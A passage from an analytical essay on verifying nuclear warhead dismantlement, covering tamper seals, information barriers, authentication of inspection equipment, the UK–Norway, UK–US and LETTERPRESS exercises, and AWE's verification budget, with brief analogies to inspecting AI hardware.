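Kouzes and colleagues say that equipment must stay protected between visits, or the inspectors will have to repeat some of their checks. They recommend combining seals with video cameras, because an intruder would then have to defeat two different systems at once. A joint seal, which neither party can open alone without leaving a trace, also reassures the host that the inspectors have not secretly inserted anything.

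However, seals can be forged. Anderson and colleagues report that a skilful counterfeiter could probably copy any tag on the commercial market, so AWE was working on tags with random patterns that nobody can reproduce. In its experiments, people comparing pictures of the patterns by eye did better than a computer, which could make mistakes when the lighting changed. AWE had also begun weaving optical fibres into enclosures so that cutting through the wall would alter the light in the fibres, but it did not yet know whether this was the best approach.

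Johnston and Warner are more pessimistic in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*. They tested security devices at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and say they often found measures, including some in nuclear safeguards, that looked secure but would hardly hinder a real adversary. A joint project may be particularly prone to this because both governments will want to announce that the equipment works.

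### After one party has had the instrument alone

After inspectors measure a warhead, they may want to take the instrument home to check that it worked properly. The host may refuse because the instrument may still hold traces of the secret spectrum, possibly in a memory that the inspectors built in and the host failed to find. Tolk therefore rules out random selection for any system that has already measured a sensitive item.

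The instrument stays with the host, perhaps until the next inspection six months later. By then the inspectors may not want to use it, because the host has had plenty of time to change it since they examined it. Another thorough examination would mean opening the parts that the host considers secret. Unless the seals are convincing, the instrument is useless to the inspectors, even if it works perfectly.

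The same problem arises in reverse when the inspectors have had sole custody of an instrument. The host will want to certify it again before it goes near a warhead, and if the host does that in private, the inspectors lose custody. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, write that after thirty years of research nobody had demonstrated a system that a host would allow near secret items and that would also give an inspector high confidence.

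One expensive solution is to treat the sensitive modules as disposable. The host keeps or destroys them after each measurement, and the parties take new ones from the sealed store. In the example above, 20 copies would then allow at most 10 measurements.

### Hardware from the host, firmware from the inspector

Most of these methods assume that one party has supplied the whole instrument and the other has to become equally confident in it. *FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017), a joint report by Sandia and AWE, observes that one side generally starts with more confidence in the equipment.

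*An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) suggests dividing the instrument so that each party supplies the modules it cares about most, with a mechanism that lets the other party trust them. A team at Sandia has since worked out a version of this idea. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that uses an FPGA because it has fewer unnecessary functions than an ordinary microprocessor. The same hardware is meant to work with many kinds of sensor, so that the parties need to approve it only once.

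*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes an instrument whose parts come from both the host and the inspector. The instrument has a "red" side, which processes the secret data, and a "black" side, which receives only the permitted answer and displays it. The host supplies the red hardware, and the inspector supplies the firmware, the software that controls that hardware. Each party also brings its own black side.

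The host built the red board, so the inspector cannot hide a transmitter on it, and the inspector wrote the program, so the host cannot put a hidden switch in it. The host also gains little by wiring its own light to turn green, because the inspector's black side gets the answer separately.

The design still leaves each side with ways to cheat. The inspector could write firmware that hides secret information in a harmless-looking answer, so the host has to read the firmware before allowing it into the instrument. Such leaks can be subtle. In Tolk's example, a short counting time would suggest a strong radioactive source. Kütt and Glaser's own prototype stops after 262,144 counts, which takes a little over two minutes at 2,000 counts a second. With a source twice as strong, it would finish in about half the time, and an inspector could measure the difference with a wristwatch. Designers can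 prevent this leak by delaying every answer until a fixed time has passed, but only if they anticipate it.

More simply, the host could build hardware that ignores the detector and feeds the inspector's firmware a recording of a real warhead. The firmware would analyse the false data correctly and report a pass. Separate supply doesn't prevent this, so the inspector would still want to choose the red hardware at random from many copies and take some of them apart. Brotz and colleagues present the system as a design concept, and a good test would be to have one team build dishonest hardware for another team's honest firmware.

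### From 4,237 transistors to billions

How well any teardown works depends on how complicated the chip is. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016) says processors are probably the hardest components to verify. It compares custom chips, FPGAs and general-purpose processors by cost and by how many unneeded functions each contains. A custom chip can leave out everything the measurement doesn't need, but designing one for a few dozen instruments is expensive.

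Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around an Apple IIe home computer, whose 1970s-era 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip, reconstructed its entire circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors, so an inspector would have an independent drawing to compare it with. Today's processors have billions of transistors. A person checking one transistor per second could finish a 6502 in about 71 minutes but would need nearly 32 years to check one billion transistors.

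The parts have also become much smaller. The 6502 uses 8-micron technology, which *Vintage Verification* (Glaser and Kutt, 2018) describes as about 600 times larger than 14-nanometre technology. A visible-light microscope can distinguish details down to roughly 0.2 microns, or 200 nanometres, which is ample for the 6502 but far too coarse for a 14-nanometre structure. Electron and X-ray microscopes can resolve much finer detail, but the inspector then has to collect and compare an enormous number of images, and the planted switch might consist of only a few transistors.

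Kütt and Glaser tested whether the old computer could distinguish a cobalt-60 reference object from the same object with a weak caesium-137 source added. They took 150 measurements of each arrangement, and the two sets of results were clearly separated. The program occupies about 4,000 bytes, short enough for a person to read in full. By comparison, one American information barrier ran Windows XP, and the UK–Norway instrument used a modern 8-bit controller with no commercial operating system.

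The processor's age is a further safeguard, because nobody designing a chip in the 1970s could have planned to cheat a warhead inspection decades later. However, manufacturers still make the 6502, so inspectors would have to establish that a particular chip is old or matches the original circuit. Kütt and Glaser planned to study X-ray microscopy for this purpose. Their machine also contains a commercial high-voltage module and a chip that digitises the detector's signals, and a host could tamper with either one without altering the 6502.

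Kouzes and colleagues expected the cost of authentication to rise faster than confidence, which would never reach 100%. A simple processor improves this trade-off for the inspector, but only where it is fast enough. The 6502 runs at 1 MHz, which is enough for a detector that registers a couple of thousand gamma rays a second. A device that monitors traffic between AI chips may have to handle billions of bits a second, so its designers will need modern chips that nobody can check transistor by transistor.

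## Role-play inspections and student experiments

Taking an instrument apart can show that nobody has altered it, but a nervous host must still let it into a guarded building, and the inspectors must believe its result. Britain and Norway role-played inspections to look for problems at this stage. They held three exercises between 2008 and 2010, then a series with students. In 2017 they joined Sweden and the United States for two weeks of role-play on an old British nuclear base.

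### Torland and Luvania

A team of British and Norwegian planners wrote a treaty between two invented countries. The Kingdom of Torland, a weapon state, declared that it would dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs, and invited the Republic of Luvania, a non-weapon state, to check the dismantlement of one of them. Luvania's inspectors had to confirm that the declaration was true and keep track of the bomb's core throughout. Torland had to show that it was keeping its word without revealing secrets. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the bomb's plutonium.

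In the first two exercises, Norway played Torland and Britain played Luvania, so each side had to deal with the other's concerns. The British inspectors made a familiarisation visit in 2008 to agree on arrangements and returned in June 2009 to monitor the dismantlement. UK government slides list a "mutual will to succeed" among the assumptions.

Both visits went fairly smoothly, but the Norwegian buildings were not high-security sites, so the hosts could only simulate guarding them. The planners also thought the safety rules were less strict than those at a real weapons complex. They decided the next exercise should use a more realistic building and a much less helpful host.

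### A host with orders to be difficult

In December 2010 the players moved to an AWE site in Britain. The British now played Torland and the Norwegians played Luvania. AWE's staff added checkpoints, searches and escorts to a low-security building that had nothing to do with dismantlement. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors*, the planners told the hosts to put security first, to act as if they had little experience of inspections, and to react to requests instead of volunteering help. The Norwegian team included people who had worked as inspectors of chemical weapons sites or nuclear material.

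To prepare for later inspections, the inspectors had to understand the building where a bomb would arrive, become familiar with the containers, try out some seals, and consider where to put a radiation detector with an information barrier. They had one day to negotiate and one day for the visit.

On the first day, the inspectors asked for building plans to find any route Torland could use to move material out secretly. The hosts refused because the layout was part of the site's physical protection. They also refused to allow a satellite-navigation reading or to say how the container was made. They put off a request to measure background radiation, which might have revealed what else went on in the building.

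The inspectors then found that they had misread the paperwork. They had assumed that Torland kept its bombs in the "storage/receipt facility". The hosts explained that it was only an area for inspections and that they would bring a bomb there when the time came. They would not say where the bombs were stored.

Torland allowed two visits of at most 75 minutes, with four inspectors each time, and cited explosives and radiation safety. In its account, the UK-Norway Initiative admits that the hosts also set these limits because short visits by small groups are easier to guard. An inspector in a real case could not tell how much of such a limit was for safety and how much was for the hosts' convenience.

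The inspectors and hosts had another misunderstanding on the second day, over the 75 minutes allowed in the facility. The inspectors thought "the facility" meant the room with the container, while the hosts meant the whole building, including the area where everyone had to change into protective clothing. Changing used up a significant part of the visit. Once inside, the inspectors had to stay on marked walkways, and covers hid some of the equipment. The hosts kept the inspectors' notepads and gave them photocopies after a security check.

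The players used the seals to try random selection, the engineers' main answer to suspicious equipment. The hosts supplied seals of a type that both sides had agreed on. The inspectors picked two sets at random, one to take away for destructive testing and the other to use on the container. A host carried the second set in a clear plastic bag so that the inspectors could watch it all the way.

Both sides nevertheless lost sight of the bag at some points on the way in. The inspectors could not have learned from their tests on the first set whether somebody had swapped a seal during one of those gaps. The engineers at Los Alamos had warned that random selection makes custody harder, and here custody lapsed within a single day, over a short distance, even though the two sides were friends.

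The UK-Norway Initiative says that the inspectors achieved their overall objectives, but with low confidence in the results. That assessment is generous, because although the inspectors entered the building and saw the container, they could not identify possible routes for moving material out. Without knowing how the container was made, they could not judge whether the seals or the detector would work on it. They also left without understanding how the building fitted into the rest of the dismantlement.

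Plant (2019) reports in *The Disarmament Laboratory* that Norwegian participants called the visit a turning point, because it convinced them that the security problems their British colleagues kept raising were genuine. By then the two countries had been working together for more than three years. So even a trusting ally may suspect that a host is exaggerating, and may need to see a guarded building to be convinced otherwise. In this case, though, the British had staged the building for the visit.

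### Why equipment needs an agreed setting

The 2010 visit helps explain why Norway and the United Kingdom warn that equipment designed without a particular treaty in mind may be unusable.

An instrument could pass every laboratory test and still be unusable in the inspection room. Suppose changing clothes takes 15 minutes on the way in and 15 on the way out. The 75-minute visit then leaves 45 minutes next to the container, just enough for an instrument that takes 10 minutes to set up and 30 to count gamma rays. If an item is close to the pass mark, the inspectors might want to count for four times as long, but that takes two hours. A germanium detector also needs cooling, and the officials responsible for explosives safety may object to the cooler.

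Authentication also depends on the setting. An instrument that inspectors carry in and out on the same day faces different threats from one that stays in the host's building between visits, and engineers who don't know which the agreement will require may guard against the wrong threats. Norway and the United Kingdom therefore say that nobody can work out which risks authentication should address without considering the inspection procedures.

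The host will probably also need to change how the building normally operates, and its safety and security regulators may all have to approve the changes. The partners expect this to take a long time, which is a reason to begin before the equipment is finished.

They also suggest asking why a piece of information is secret before refusing to share it. A building plan and a warhead design may have the same classification, but a host can show inspectors the plan and then move its guards or add a lock to compensate, whereas it cannot compensate for revealing the design. Much of what Torland withheld in 2010 was about the building. The distinction would be just as useful in a data centre, where the operator may regard both the floor plan and a model's weights as confidential.

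The partners still see value in early trials of general-purpose equipment in a specific scenario, because the trials show researchers what gets in the way. But two governments that jointly build a device before agreeing on the inspection rules should expect to redesign it.

### Trust, confidence and student inspectors

The 2010 exercise left the partners with low confidence and no clear idea of what that meant. They wanted to know how inspectors gain or lose confidence, whether anyone can measure it, and how much is enough. They took these questions to King's College London, and together they designed a series of student exercises.

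The King's researchers distinguished between "confidence" and "trust", which people often use interchangeably. They used "confidence" for what you know to be true from evidence, and "trust" for the belief that the other side means well towards you.

Trust and the ability to verify don't always go together. Norway might trust Britain completely and still be unable to tell if Britain swapped a bomb for a dummy, while two enemies with no trust in each other might still be able to count each other's missile silos by satellite. Norway and the United Kingdom say that a system for verifying dismantlement must produce high confidence however much or little the parties trust each other. In *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, Allen, Bowen and colleagues (2016) doubt that inspectors can ever fully meet this standard, because the host will always have to hide something.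 They studied the role trust plays when verification falls short.

The first student exercise took place in 2013. There had been six by April 2015 and, according to slides from Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 2016), eight by November 2016. Participants in the first six came from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States, and worked in facilities associated with a research reactor at Kjeller in Norway.

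Each exercise began with lectures on warhead verification and a briefing. The students received documents setting out the treaty's aims, the inspection procedures and everyone's rights. The organisers wanted to prevent the confusion about the role-play itself that had affected the 2010 exercise. If a student doubted the host, the researchers could then be more certain that the doubt came from something in the inspection and not from a badly written rule.

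The researchers controlled technical information, which bears on confidence, and human factors, which bear on trust, and observed how these affected the students' overall assessment of the inspection. They used questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation. They also collected the students' reactions during play, which is valuable because people who know how an inspection ended tend to misremember how sure they were partway through.

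The project's findings appeared first in conference papers, including Elbahtimy, Bowen and Moran's *Trust and the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2017), and then in a book by Bowen, Elbahtimy and colleagues, *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2018). Allen and colleagues describe the data as qualitative. Such data are better for understanding how people reach a judgement than for measuring how much any one factor affects it.

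By 2015, before the analysis of the student data was finished, Norway and the United Kingdom had drawn some lessons from their exercises. Inspectors grew more confident when they isolated the declared item and kept custody of it, when they understood how the building worked, and when the host went out of its way to help. They lost confidence when the host's information was vague or inconsistent.

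The partners warned that inspectors who know their hosts well may start to like them, and so believe they have checked things when they have not. Knowing the site well is useful, though, because it helps inspectors spot something out of the ordinary, such as a trolley that always comes on Tuesday turning up on Thursday.

With so few exercises, such effects would be hard to measure even with perfect data. Suppose three of six exercises had a helpful host and three an unhelpful one, and every group with a helpful host came out more confident than every group with an unhelpful one. There are 20 ways to choose three exercises out of six, so chance alone would produce that perfect split 5% of the time. With eight exercises, four of each kind, the figure falls to 1 in 70, or about 1.4%. Anything short of a perfect split would be weaker evidence. Having many students in each exercise helps less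 than it seems to, because students on the same team meet the same host and talk to each other.

Russian participation is the closest this series came to involving rivals. It shows that people from a Russian university could work under shared rules with British and Norwegian organisers, at least in those years. However, the students were not protecting real warheads or answering to a ministry, so their participation is weak evidence of how the Russian government would behave.

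King's and AWE have continued with similar work. In *Gameful Simulations for Exploring Nuclear Arms Control Treaty Verification*, McNeill, Borgo and colleagues (2024) use game-like simulations to study a whole treaty as one system. They assume that even a state that intends to comply will probably want to disclose as little as possible.

### Two weeks at RAF Honington

Britain, the United States, Norway and Sweden held the largest of these exercises, LETTERPRESS, in October 2017 at RAF Honington, an air base in England where Britain once kept nuclear weapons. The four countries make up the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, whose first exploratory meeting Britain hosted in 2015.

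LETTERPRESS was far more realistic than anything Britain and Norway had done by themselves. Plant writes that the players used cases and containers from the WE177, a British nuclear bomb retired in 1998, as well as realistic handling procedures and much of the base's surviving nuclear infrastructure. An inspector who sees a real bomb case on its trolley, in a building designed for it, runs into practical problems that a planner in an office would not have thought of.

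The scenario was also closer to present-day arms control. Torland had been dismantling its last bombs, a step that would probably come late in real disarmament. At Honington, the inspectors monitored the withdrawal of warheads from deployment, which existing weapon states could agree to much sooner.

According to Plant, this was the first time the United States had taken part in verification research with non-weapon states, and the first such project to involve several weapon states and several non-weapon states. A senior Swedish participant told him that they had never learned as much in any other two weeks, which is high praise for the exercise, though only as training.

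Outsiders have had much less information about LETTERPRESS. Plant wrote in October 2019 that the partners had given only very general briefings and, unlike Britain and Norway after their exercises, had released no detailed report. He overlooked or did not count *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019), a journal article published that June. The article describes the site, the aims of the inspection, the technologies and some lessons, and concludes that the multilateral inspection body succeeded "in-play" (within the scenario) and that states with and without nuclear weapons could both contribute.

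The account of the 2010 exercise is useful because it records who refused what, when the players misunderstood each other, and where they lost sight of the seals. Anyone designing verification equipment would learn more from a full report on LETTERPRESS with that kind of detail than from an article of highlights by members of the group.

Plant suspects the partners disagreed about how ambitious to be. In 2016 they planned to give other countries a model verification protocol, a text setting out how inspections should work. By 2018 they were promising only "model verification strategies". He wonders whether the British and American governments were more comfortable with the vaguer wording, because a model protocol looks more like something they might one day have to sign. He is guessing from small changes in diplomatic language, but he knows the programme well, having presented AWE's verification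 research at a conference in 2016.

The group had also meant the exercise to be repeatable. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) reported that in November 2017 the US nuclear weapons agency described it as one of many planned. The following April, the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership still offered other countries hands-on experience in its *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018). But Plant thought further exercises like it were unlikely because of the cost. He put the budget of Britain's entire verification research programme at £2–3 million a year.

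In a November 2021 working paper, the four countries said they had split their work into two strands, verification strategies and verification technologies, both building on the lessons of 2017. They planned to combine the results into a joint product, "possibly including an exercise", during the next treaty review cycle, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023*. It is unclear whether that second exercise took place. France and Germany have run two smaller dismantlement exercises, called NuDiVe, within the larger IPNDV.

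### Friends playing at distrust

All these players knew they were in a game and were probably on friendly terms, so they may not have behaved as rivals would in a real inspection. Delegates from other countries made a milder version of this objection when Britain and Norway presented the exercises in London in 2011. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Report on the UKNI Non Nuclear Weapon States Workshop*, they found the scenario realistic but noted that real inspections may be more hostile and that players from other cultures might get other results. They also counted the Norwegians' excellent English among the reasons for the project's success. The two teams could not agree on what "facility" meant even though they had little trouble talking to each other, so a team working through interpreters will have many more misunderstandings.

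A deeper problem is that nobody had much reason to cheat. The 2010 hosts had orders to be difficult, but their main goal was still to show that Torland was complying. The exercise could therefore measure how confident the inspectors felt, but not how often they were right. They came away confident in 2009 and doubtful in 2010, although the host had the same honest aim both times.

This matters for the finding that a helpful host raises confidence. The partners present it mainly as a reason for hosts to be helpful, which it is, but a government hiding warheads would also have good reason to be helpful. Suppose that inspectors approve 90% of helpful hosts who are honest and 80% of helpful hosts who are cheating. Their approval would then raise the odds that a helpful host is honest by only 12.5%. Researchers need both percentages to know whether inspectors' confidence is evidence of honesty,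 and an exercise with only honest hosts cannot measure the second.

The partners can reply that they never set out to prove an inspection system secure. The planners of the 2010 exercise accepted in advance that the inspectors might finish unsatisfied, and would count the exercise a success if it fully explored how security affects an inspection. The London delegates also valued the exercises for revealing new issues and reducing the risk of failure later.

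This reply is good but incomplete. If friends lose track of a bag of seals, rivals probably will too, and finding this out in a game does much less harm. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that participants' confidence also "could be easily disrupted" in the 2011 monitored dismantlement exercise by Britain and the United States, who are even closer nuclear allies. Problems found among friends are therefore fairly strong evidence that rivals would have them too, but successes among friends, including the one within the exercise at Honington, are much weaker evidence that rivals would succeed.

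Even the problems from 2010 need careful interpretation, because the planners scripted some of them. They told the hosts to act inexperienced and volunteer no information, and they allowed one day for talks and one for visits, where a real agreement would probably allow months. A second meeting would have cleared up some of the confusion, but the container would have stayed secret however many meetings the players held.

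A harder exercise could be run without real warheads. The organisers could secretly tell some host teams to swap the container's contents or replace the seals, and offer them a prize if they were not caught. The inspectors would know that some hosts were cheating but not which ones, and would win a prize for telling the cheaters from the honest hosts. They would also lose points for accusing an honest host, because a false accusation could wreck a real treaty. Over enough rounds, this would show whether inspectors do better with an instrument they helped to design than with one the host gives them.

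## Measurements on real warheads: Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment

An exercise with cobalt-60 cannot show whether a detector would recognise a warhead. Norway cannot help test this on real weapons because the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars its access to them, but the United States can. In April 2001, American and British scientists began measuring British warheads together at AWE.

AWE develops and builds Britain's warheads. Its headquarters are at Aldermaston, west of London, and it assembles and dismantles the weapons at nearby Burghfield. Only a few of its staff work on verification.

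### Taking Chevaline apart

In the 1998 Strategic Defence Review, the British government kept its nuclear weapons but promised to develop ways of verifying reductions, starting with an 18-month study at AWE. The government wanted "a significant national capability" ready for when British weapons became part of international negotiations.

AWE's *Confidence, Security and Verification* (2000) presents the results of that study. It reports that radiation detectors can reveal a good deal about a simple plutonium warhead but become less accurate as the design gets more complicated, as in a two-stage thermonuclear weapon. Under a worldwide treaty, inspectors would also face many designs they knew little about. The team therefore doubted that radiation measurements alone could confirm that an object was a warhead. Once inspectors had accepted a warhead as genuine, however, they could track it through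 dismantlement by comparing its radiation at each step.

AWE had a good opportunity to collect such measurements because it was dismantling Chevaline, a system of modified warheads and decoys that Britain had used from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. Plant infers that these were the warheads the Americans helped to measure. Anderson and colleagues also list Trident warheads, the type now in service, among those that AWE has measured. They call the results "surprise-free", but the measurements confirmed that a detailed gamma-ray spectrum reveals classified information.

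Plutonium is much easier to detect than uranium. According to Anderson and colleagues, a kilogram of weapons-grade plutonium emits about 60,000 neutrons a second, and a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium about one. At those rates, 4 kg of the plutonium would emit 240,000 neutrons a second, and 25 kg of the uranium would emit 25. A detector with a face of a tenth of a square metre, placed a metre away, would intercept about 0.8% of the neutrons if nothing blocked their path. That is roughly 1,900 a second from the plutonium and one every five seconds from the uranium, a signal that the natural background could easily hide.

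Inspectors can get a stronger signal from uranium by firing neutrons at it and measuring what comes out, a method called active interrogation. But the equipment produces radiation, so people must keep away or work behind shielding, and few weapons buildings allow this method.

### Blind tests with the Americans

Britain and the United States began their cooperation at a meeting at AWE in October 2000. NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, later published a joint report with Britain on the first 15 years. The legal basis for the work was a 1958 defence agreement that lets the two countries exchange nuclear weapon secrets. If an information barrier leaked a secret during a test, only people whom both governments had already authorised would learn it, so the two countries could try out unproven equipment on real warheads.

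In March 2003, the scientists made "blind" measurements at AWE, without knowing what was in the sealed containers. They held a more elaborate test in June 2005 at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, where everyone received all the data. The organisers then presented declarations of the kind a treaty might require, and the group decided whether the measurements supported each one, contradicted it or were inconclusive. Afterwards, the organisers revealed what the objects were.

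The role-play inspections lacked this way to compare the inspectors' judgement with the truth. However, NNSA gives no score and reports only that each technique confirmed some, but not all, of the declared properties. The result was similar in 2010, when the partners tested five active techniques on unclassified objects in Idaho and none identified every object. They concluded that inspectors should combine several techniques, which also increases the amount of classified information that could leak.

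Two of the American instruments illustrate the main approaches. TRADS checks whether plutonium has the declared isotopic composition and at least a minimum mass. TRIS compares an object's gamma-ray spectrum with a template, which is the stored spectrum of an object that inspectors have already accepted as genuine. Templates let inspectors check many identical warheads quickly, but they do not solve the initialisation problem of establishing that the first warhead is genuine.

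In their 2011 exercise, the partners discovered that TRADS's estimate of the minimum mass depends heavily on assumptions about the object it is measuring. Britain and the United States could investigate this afterwards because they knew exactly what the object was. Inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons would not know, so they could not tell whether the assumptions held.

### Is all the plutonium in the box?

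The partners defined dismantlement as separating a warhead's fissile material (its plutonium or uranium) from its high explosives. In the simplest case, one container goes into the room and two come out, one with the fissile material and the other with the explosives.

Inspectors can fairly easily confirm that the first container holds some fissile material. Showing that the second holds none is harder, because shielding could hide any that is there. Inspectors most want to know that the first container holds all the fissile material from the warhead, which is harder still to show. To show this, they can either search everywhere else or measure the total mass before and after dismantlement.

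In 2012, Anderson and colleagues reported that AWE had not solved the problem of measuring plutonium mass. Gamma rays give a lower limit, since the outer layers of plutonium absorb many of the rays from inside. Neutrons give an upper limit, since chain reactions produce extra neutrons. If the two methods showed that a warhead contained between 3 and 5 kg of plutonium, and gave the same range for the container that came out, the host could have removed almost 2 kg without contradicting either measurement.

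Inspectors therefore have to rely on chain of custody. They check that the room has no hidden exits, watch the doors with radiation detectors and search again once the host has finished. This evidence about the plutonium is indirect, and its reliability is limited by how well the inspectors know the building.

### Burghfield, Pantex and Burghfield again

Britain and the United States also practised inspections in working weapons plants. In May 2002, Americans played a foreign delegation visiting Burghfield. Minor disagreements in the negotiations quickly grew into mistrust, although the teams later found compromises. The British hosts let carefully briefed staff answer questions, and the staff revealed no secrets. The hosts judged that a conversation with someone who worked there would reassure the visitors more than a prepared statement.

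The Americans took the opposite approach when they hosted a visit to Pantex, their assembly plant in Texas, in 2006. They scripted their answers, and the British visitors began to wonder whether the people reading them were actual staff. The visitors became more confident as they received more information, but the partners concluded that they could not have provided this level of access without disclosing classified information.

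In 2008, they practised following two warheads through dismantlement at Burghfield, one based on plutonium and the other on uranium. They had no information barrier ready, so a Livermore physicist did its job by hand. This was reasonable between allies, but it would not work for anyone who might suspect the physicist of lying.

Their most ambitious exercise took place at Burghfield in November 2011, after the two teams, playing invented countries, had spent 18 months negotiating an agreement and detailed procedures. The hosts dismantled a realistic mock-up of a nuclear device that contained real fissile material and simulated explosives. They worked in a "room within a room", an enclosure with cameras, seals, tamper-indicating panels and radiation detectors at the exits. The inspectors wanted to be sure that nobody had removed or replaced any fissile material.

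The teams carried out procedures for authenticating the equipment, which Britain and Norway had not done in 2009. They found that the host's certification and the inspector's authentication interfered with each other. The two countries had trouble keeping an instrument acceptable to both, even though they could tell each other almost everything.

Partly for this reason, Britain and the United States began designing a radiation portal monitor together in 2013. It is meant to detect small amounts of fissile material passing through a doorway and to meet both countries' requirements from the outset. At a workshop in 2014, experts who reviewed the 2011 exercise became more supportive of joint development.

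This is better evidence for joint design than the UK–Norway project, because the partners had first tried other equipment and run into the problem that joint design is supposed to solve. However, in 2015 NNSA still described demonstrating the monitor in a weapons plant as a future step.

### The cost of keeping Norway out

Outsiders heard little about this work for years. A March 2010 note by the UK Ministry of Defence describes the work with Norway at some length but omits the work with the United States, which had been going on for almost a decade. The partners began briefing the other recognised weapon states in 2009 but did not give a joint presentation to the wider international community until 2014.

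Plant partly attributes this silence to American politics. The George W. Bush administration was wary of verification that relied on more than a country's own capabilities, and the programme was safer without attention. He adds that this does not explain why the silence lasted into President Obama's second term.

The two projects overlapped for about eight years and differed greatly:

| | Britain and the United States | Britain and Norway |
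|---|---|---|
| First meetings | October 2000 | Early 2007 |
| Objects measured | Warheads, their components, and a mock-up with real fissile material | Cobalt-60 and plutonium samples |
| Places used for practice inspections | Working weapons plants | Norwegian sites and a low-security AWE building |
| Equipment | Many gamma and neutron instruments | One gamma-ray information barrier |
| Details available to outsiders | A summary report and some technical papers | Design files, software and detailed exercise reports |

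Plant says the achievements with Norway "do rather pale" beside those with the United States, but he doesn't regard this as a failure. At first, neither Britain nor Norway knew how the other worked, and critics worried that Britain might accidentally pass on weapon secrets. In the early years, the two countries mostly learned to work together, and they made such cooperation between weapon and non-weapon states seem normal.

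Secrecy explains only part of the gap. American laboratories had been studying warhead verification since 1963 and had far more equipment to contribute, so they would probably have achieved more than Norway even under the same restrictions. To isolate the effect of withholding information, researchers would have to vary only how much inspectors may see.

The United States ran a similar experiment, Field Test 34, in 1967. Anderson and colleagues recount that inspectors with different levels of access monitored the dismantlement of 72 objects, 40 of them real weapons and 32 fakes. At the lowest level of access, fewer than 50% of the inspectors' judgements were correct, which is worse than the 56% they would have got right by calling every object real. At the highest level, about 80% were correct.

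The organisers also tried to deceive the inspectors in 80 measurements of plutonium and uranium that came out of the process. The inspectors caught at most three attempts, or about 4%. The experiment's final report still called this a substantial risk for a cheat, which is reasonable if the host cheats many times. If each of 20 attempts independently had that chance of discovery, the inspectors would catch at least one about 53% of the time. But a host that needs to hide only one or two warheads would probably escape detection.

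These figures are old, and AWE believes it could now detect deception much better. Repeating the experiment with modern instruments and publishing the results would be useful. For now, the 1967 test is the clearest evidence that restricting access makes inspectors much worse at telling real weapons from fakes.

Britain has nonetheless started from the assumption that inspectors should learn no classified information, to see how far verification can go under that rule. Anderson and colleagues asked whether the host could release just part of the gamma-ray spectrum. AWE thought it might release some regions, but not the one between 630 and 670 keV, which reveals the plutonium's isotopic composition. It expected the same difficulty elsewhere: "If it's useful, it's too sensitive to give away." The reviewers suggested that Britain consider relaxing the rule slightly and work out which small disclosures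 would most increase inspectors' confidence.

Rivals that build AI verification hardware would be closer to Norway's position than to America's, because they could not show each other their models' weights. Each could privately test a jointly designed device on its own models, but the other would have to trust the results it reported.

### £2 million a year

AWE had three full-time staff working on verification in 2000. By 2012 it had seven, plus part-time help from colleagues that came to about 12 person-years a year. The defence secretary told Parliament in 2008 that total spending since the programme began would pass £3 million by the end of that financial year. The programme received £2.227 million in 2010–11 and £2.125 million in 2011–12, which suggests that it got more in those two years than in its first eight or nine.

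Plant estimates spending on verification research at £2–3 million a year and calls this "less than 0.01%" of government spending on nuclear weapons. The share is about 0.05% to 0.08% by his own figures, which include a nuclear budget of over £40 billion for ten years, or roughly £4 billion a year. He seems to have divided one year of research by ten years of nuclear spending, which gives 0.005% to 0.0075%. The correct share is still tiny, so the mistake barely affects his argument.

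He argues that Britain directed the programme more at disarmament diplomacy than at serious technical progress, and so did not build the capability it had promised in 1998. He was criticising his former employer, where he was lead for arms control support, according to his 2016 slides, *Arms Control Verification Research at AWE*. He points out that the United States gave about $5 million a year to university research on verification, more than Britain spent on its entire programme, while British academics worked only as AWE's subcontractors. AWE also appears to have left out the military unit that carries out Britain's existing arms control duties.

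British politics at the time fit this account. In March 2007, more than a quarter of Labour members of Parliament voted against their government's plan to renew Trident. Three months later, the foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said that Britain should be a "disarmament laboratory". On this account, verification research let ministers show sceptics that they were working on disarmament while they kept the weapons. Plant calls this explanation "rather cynical" and warns against treating it as the whole truth.

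The work with the United States is the best evidence against him, because a government interested only in praise would be unlikely to have kept its most advanced verification work quiet for so long. The publicity for the Norwegian project suggests a diplomatic motive, but the measurements and exercises with the United States look like a real attempt to learn how inspections could work.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much AWE learned. The Ministry of Defence invited Anderson and colleagues to review the programme and gave some of them security clearance, but did not show them the internal reports on the experiments. They found the list of published achievements "perhaps disappointing" after more than ten years and judged the resources seriously insufficient. The programme's most valuable evidence is largely secret, so other countries have to trust Britain's account of it, much as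 inspectors have to trust the output of an information barrier.

The case for the programme is that it prepares Britain, at very little cost, for negotiations it may enter one day. Plant accepts that a small budget might seem sensible while Britain is unlikely to join a nuclear arms control treaty. But Britain and the United States needed a decade of preparation before their 2011 exercise, which shows why it's worth starting early. Britain also got more than its budget paid for, because American laboratories brought their own instruments and AWE was already dismantling the first warheads measured.

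### More warheads and another exercise

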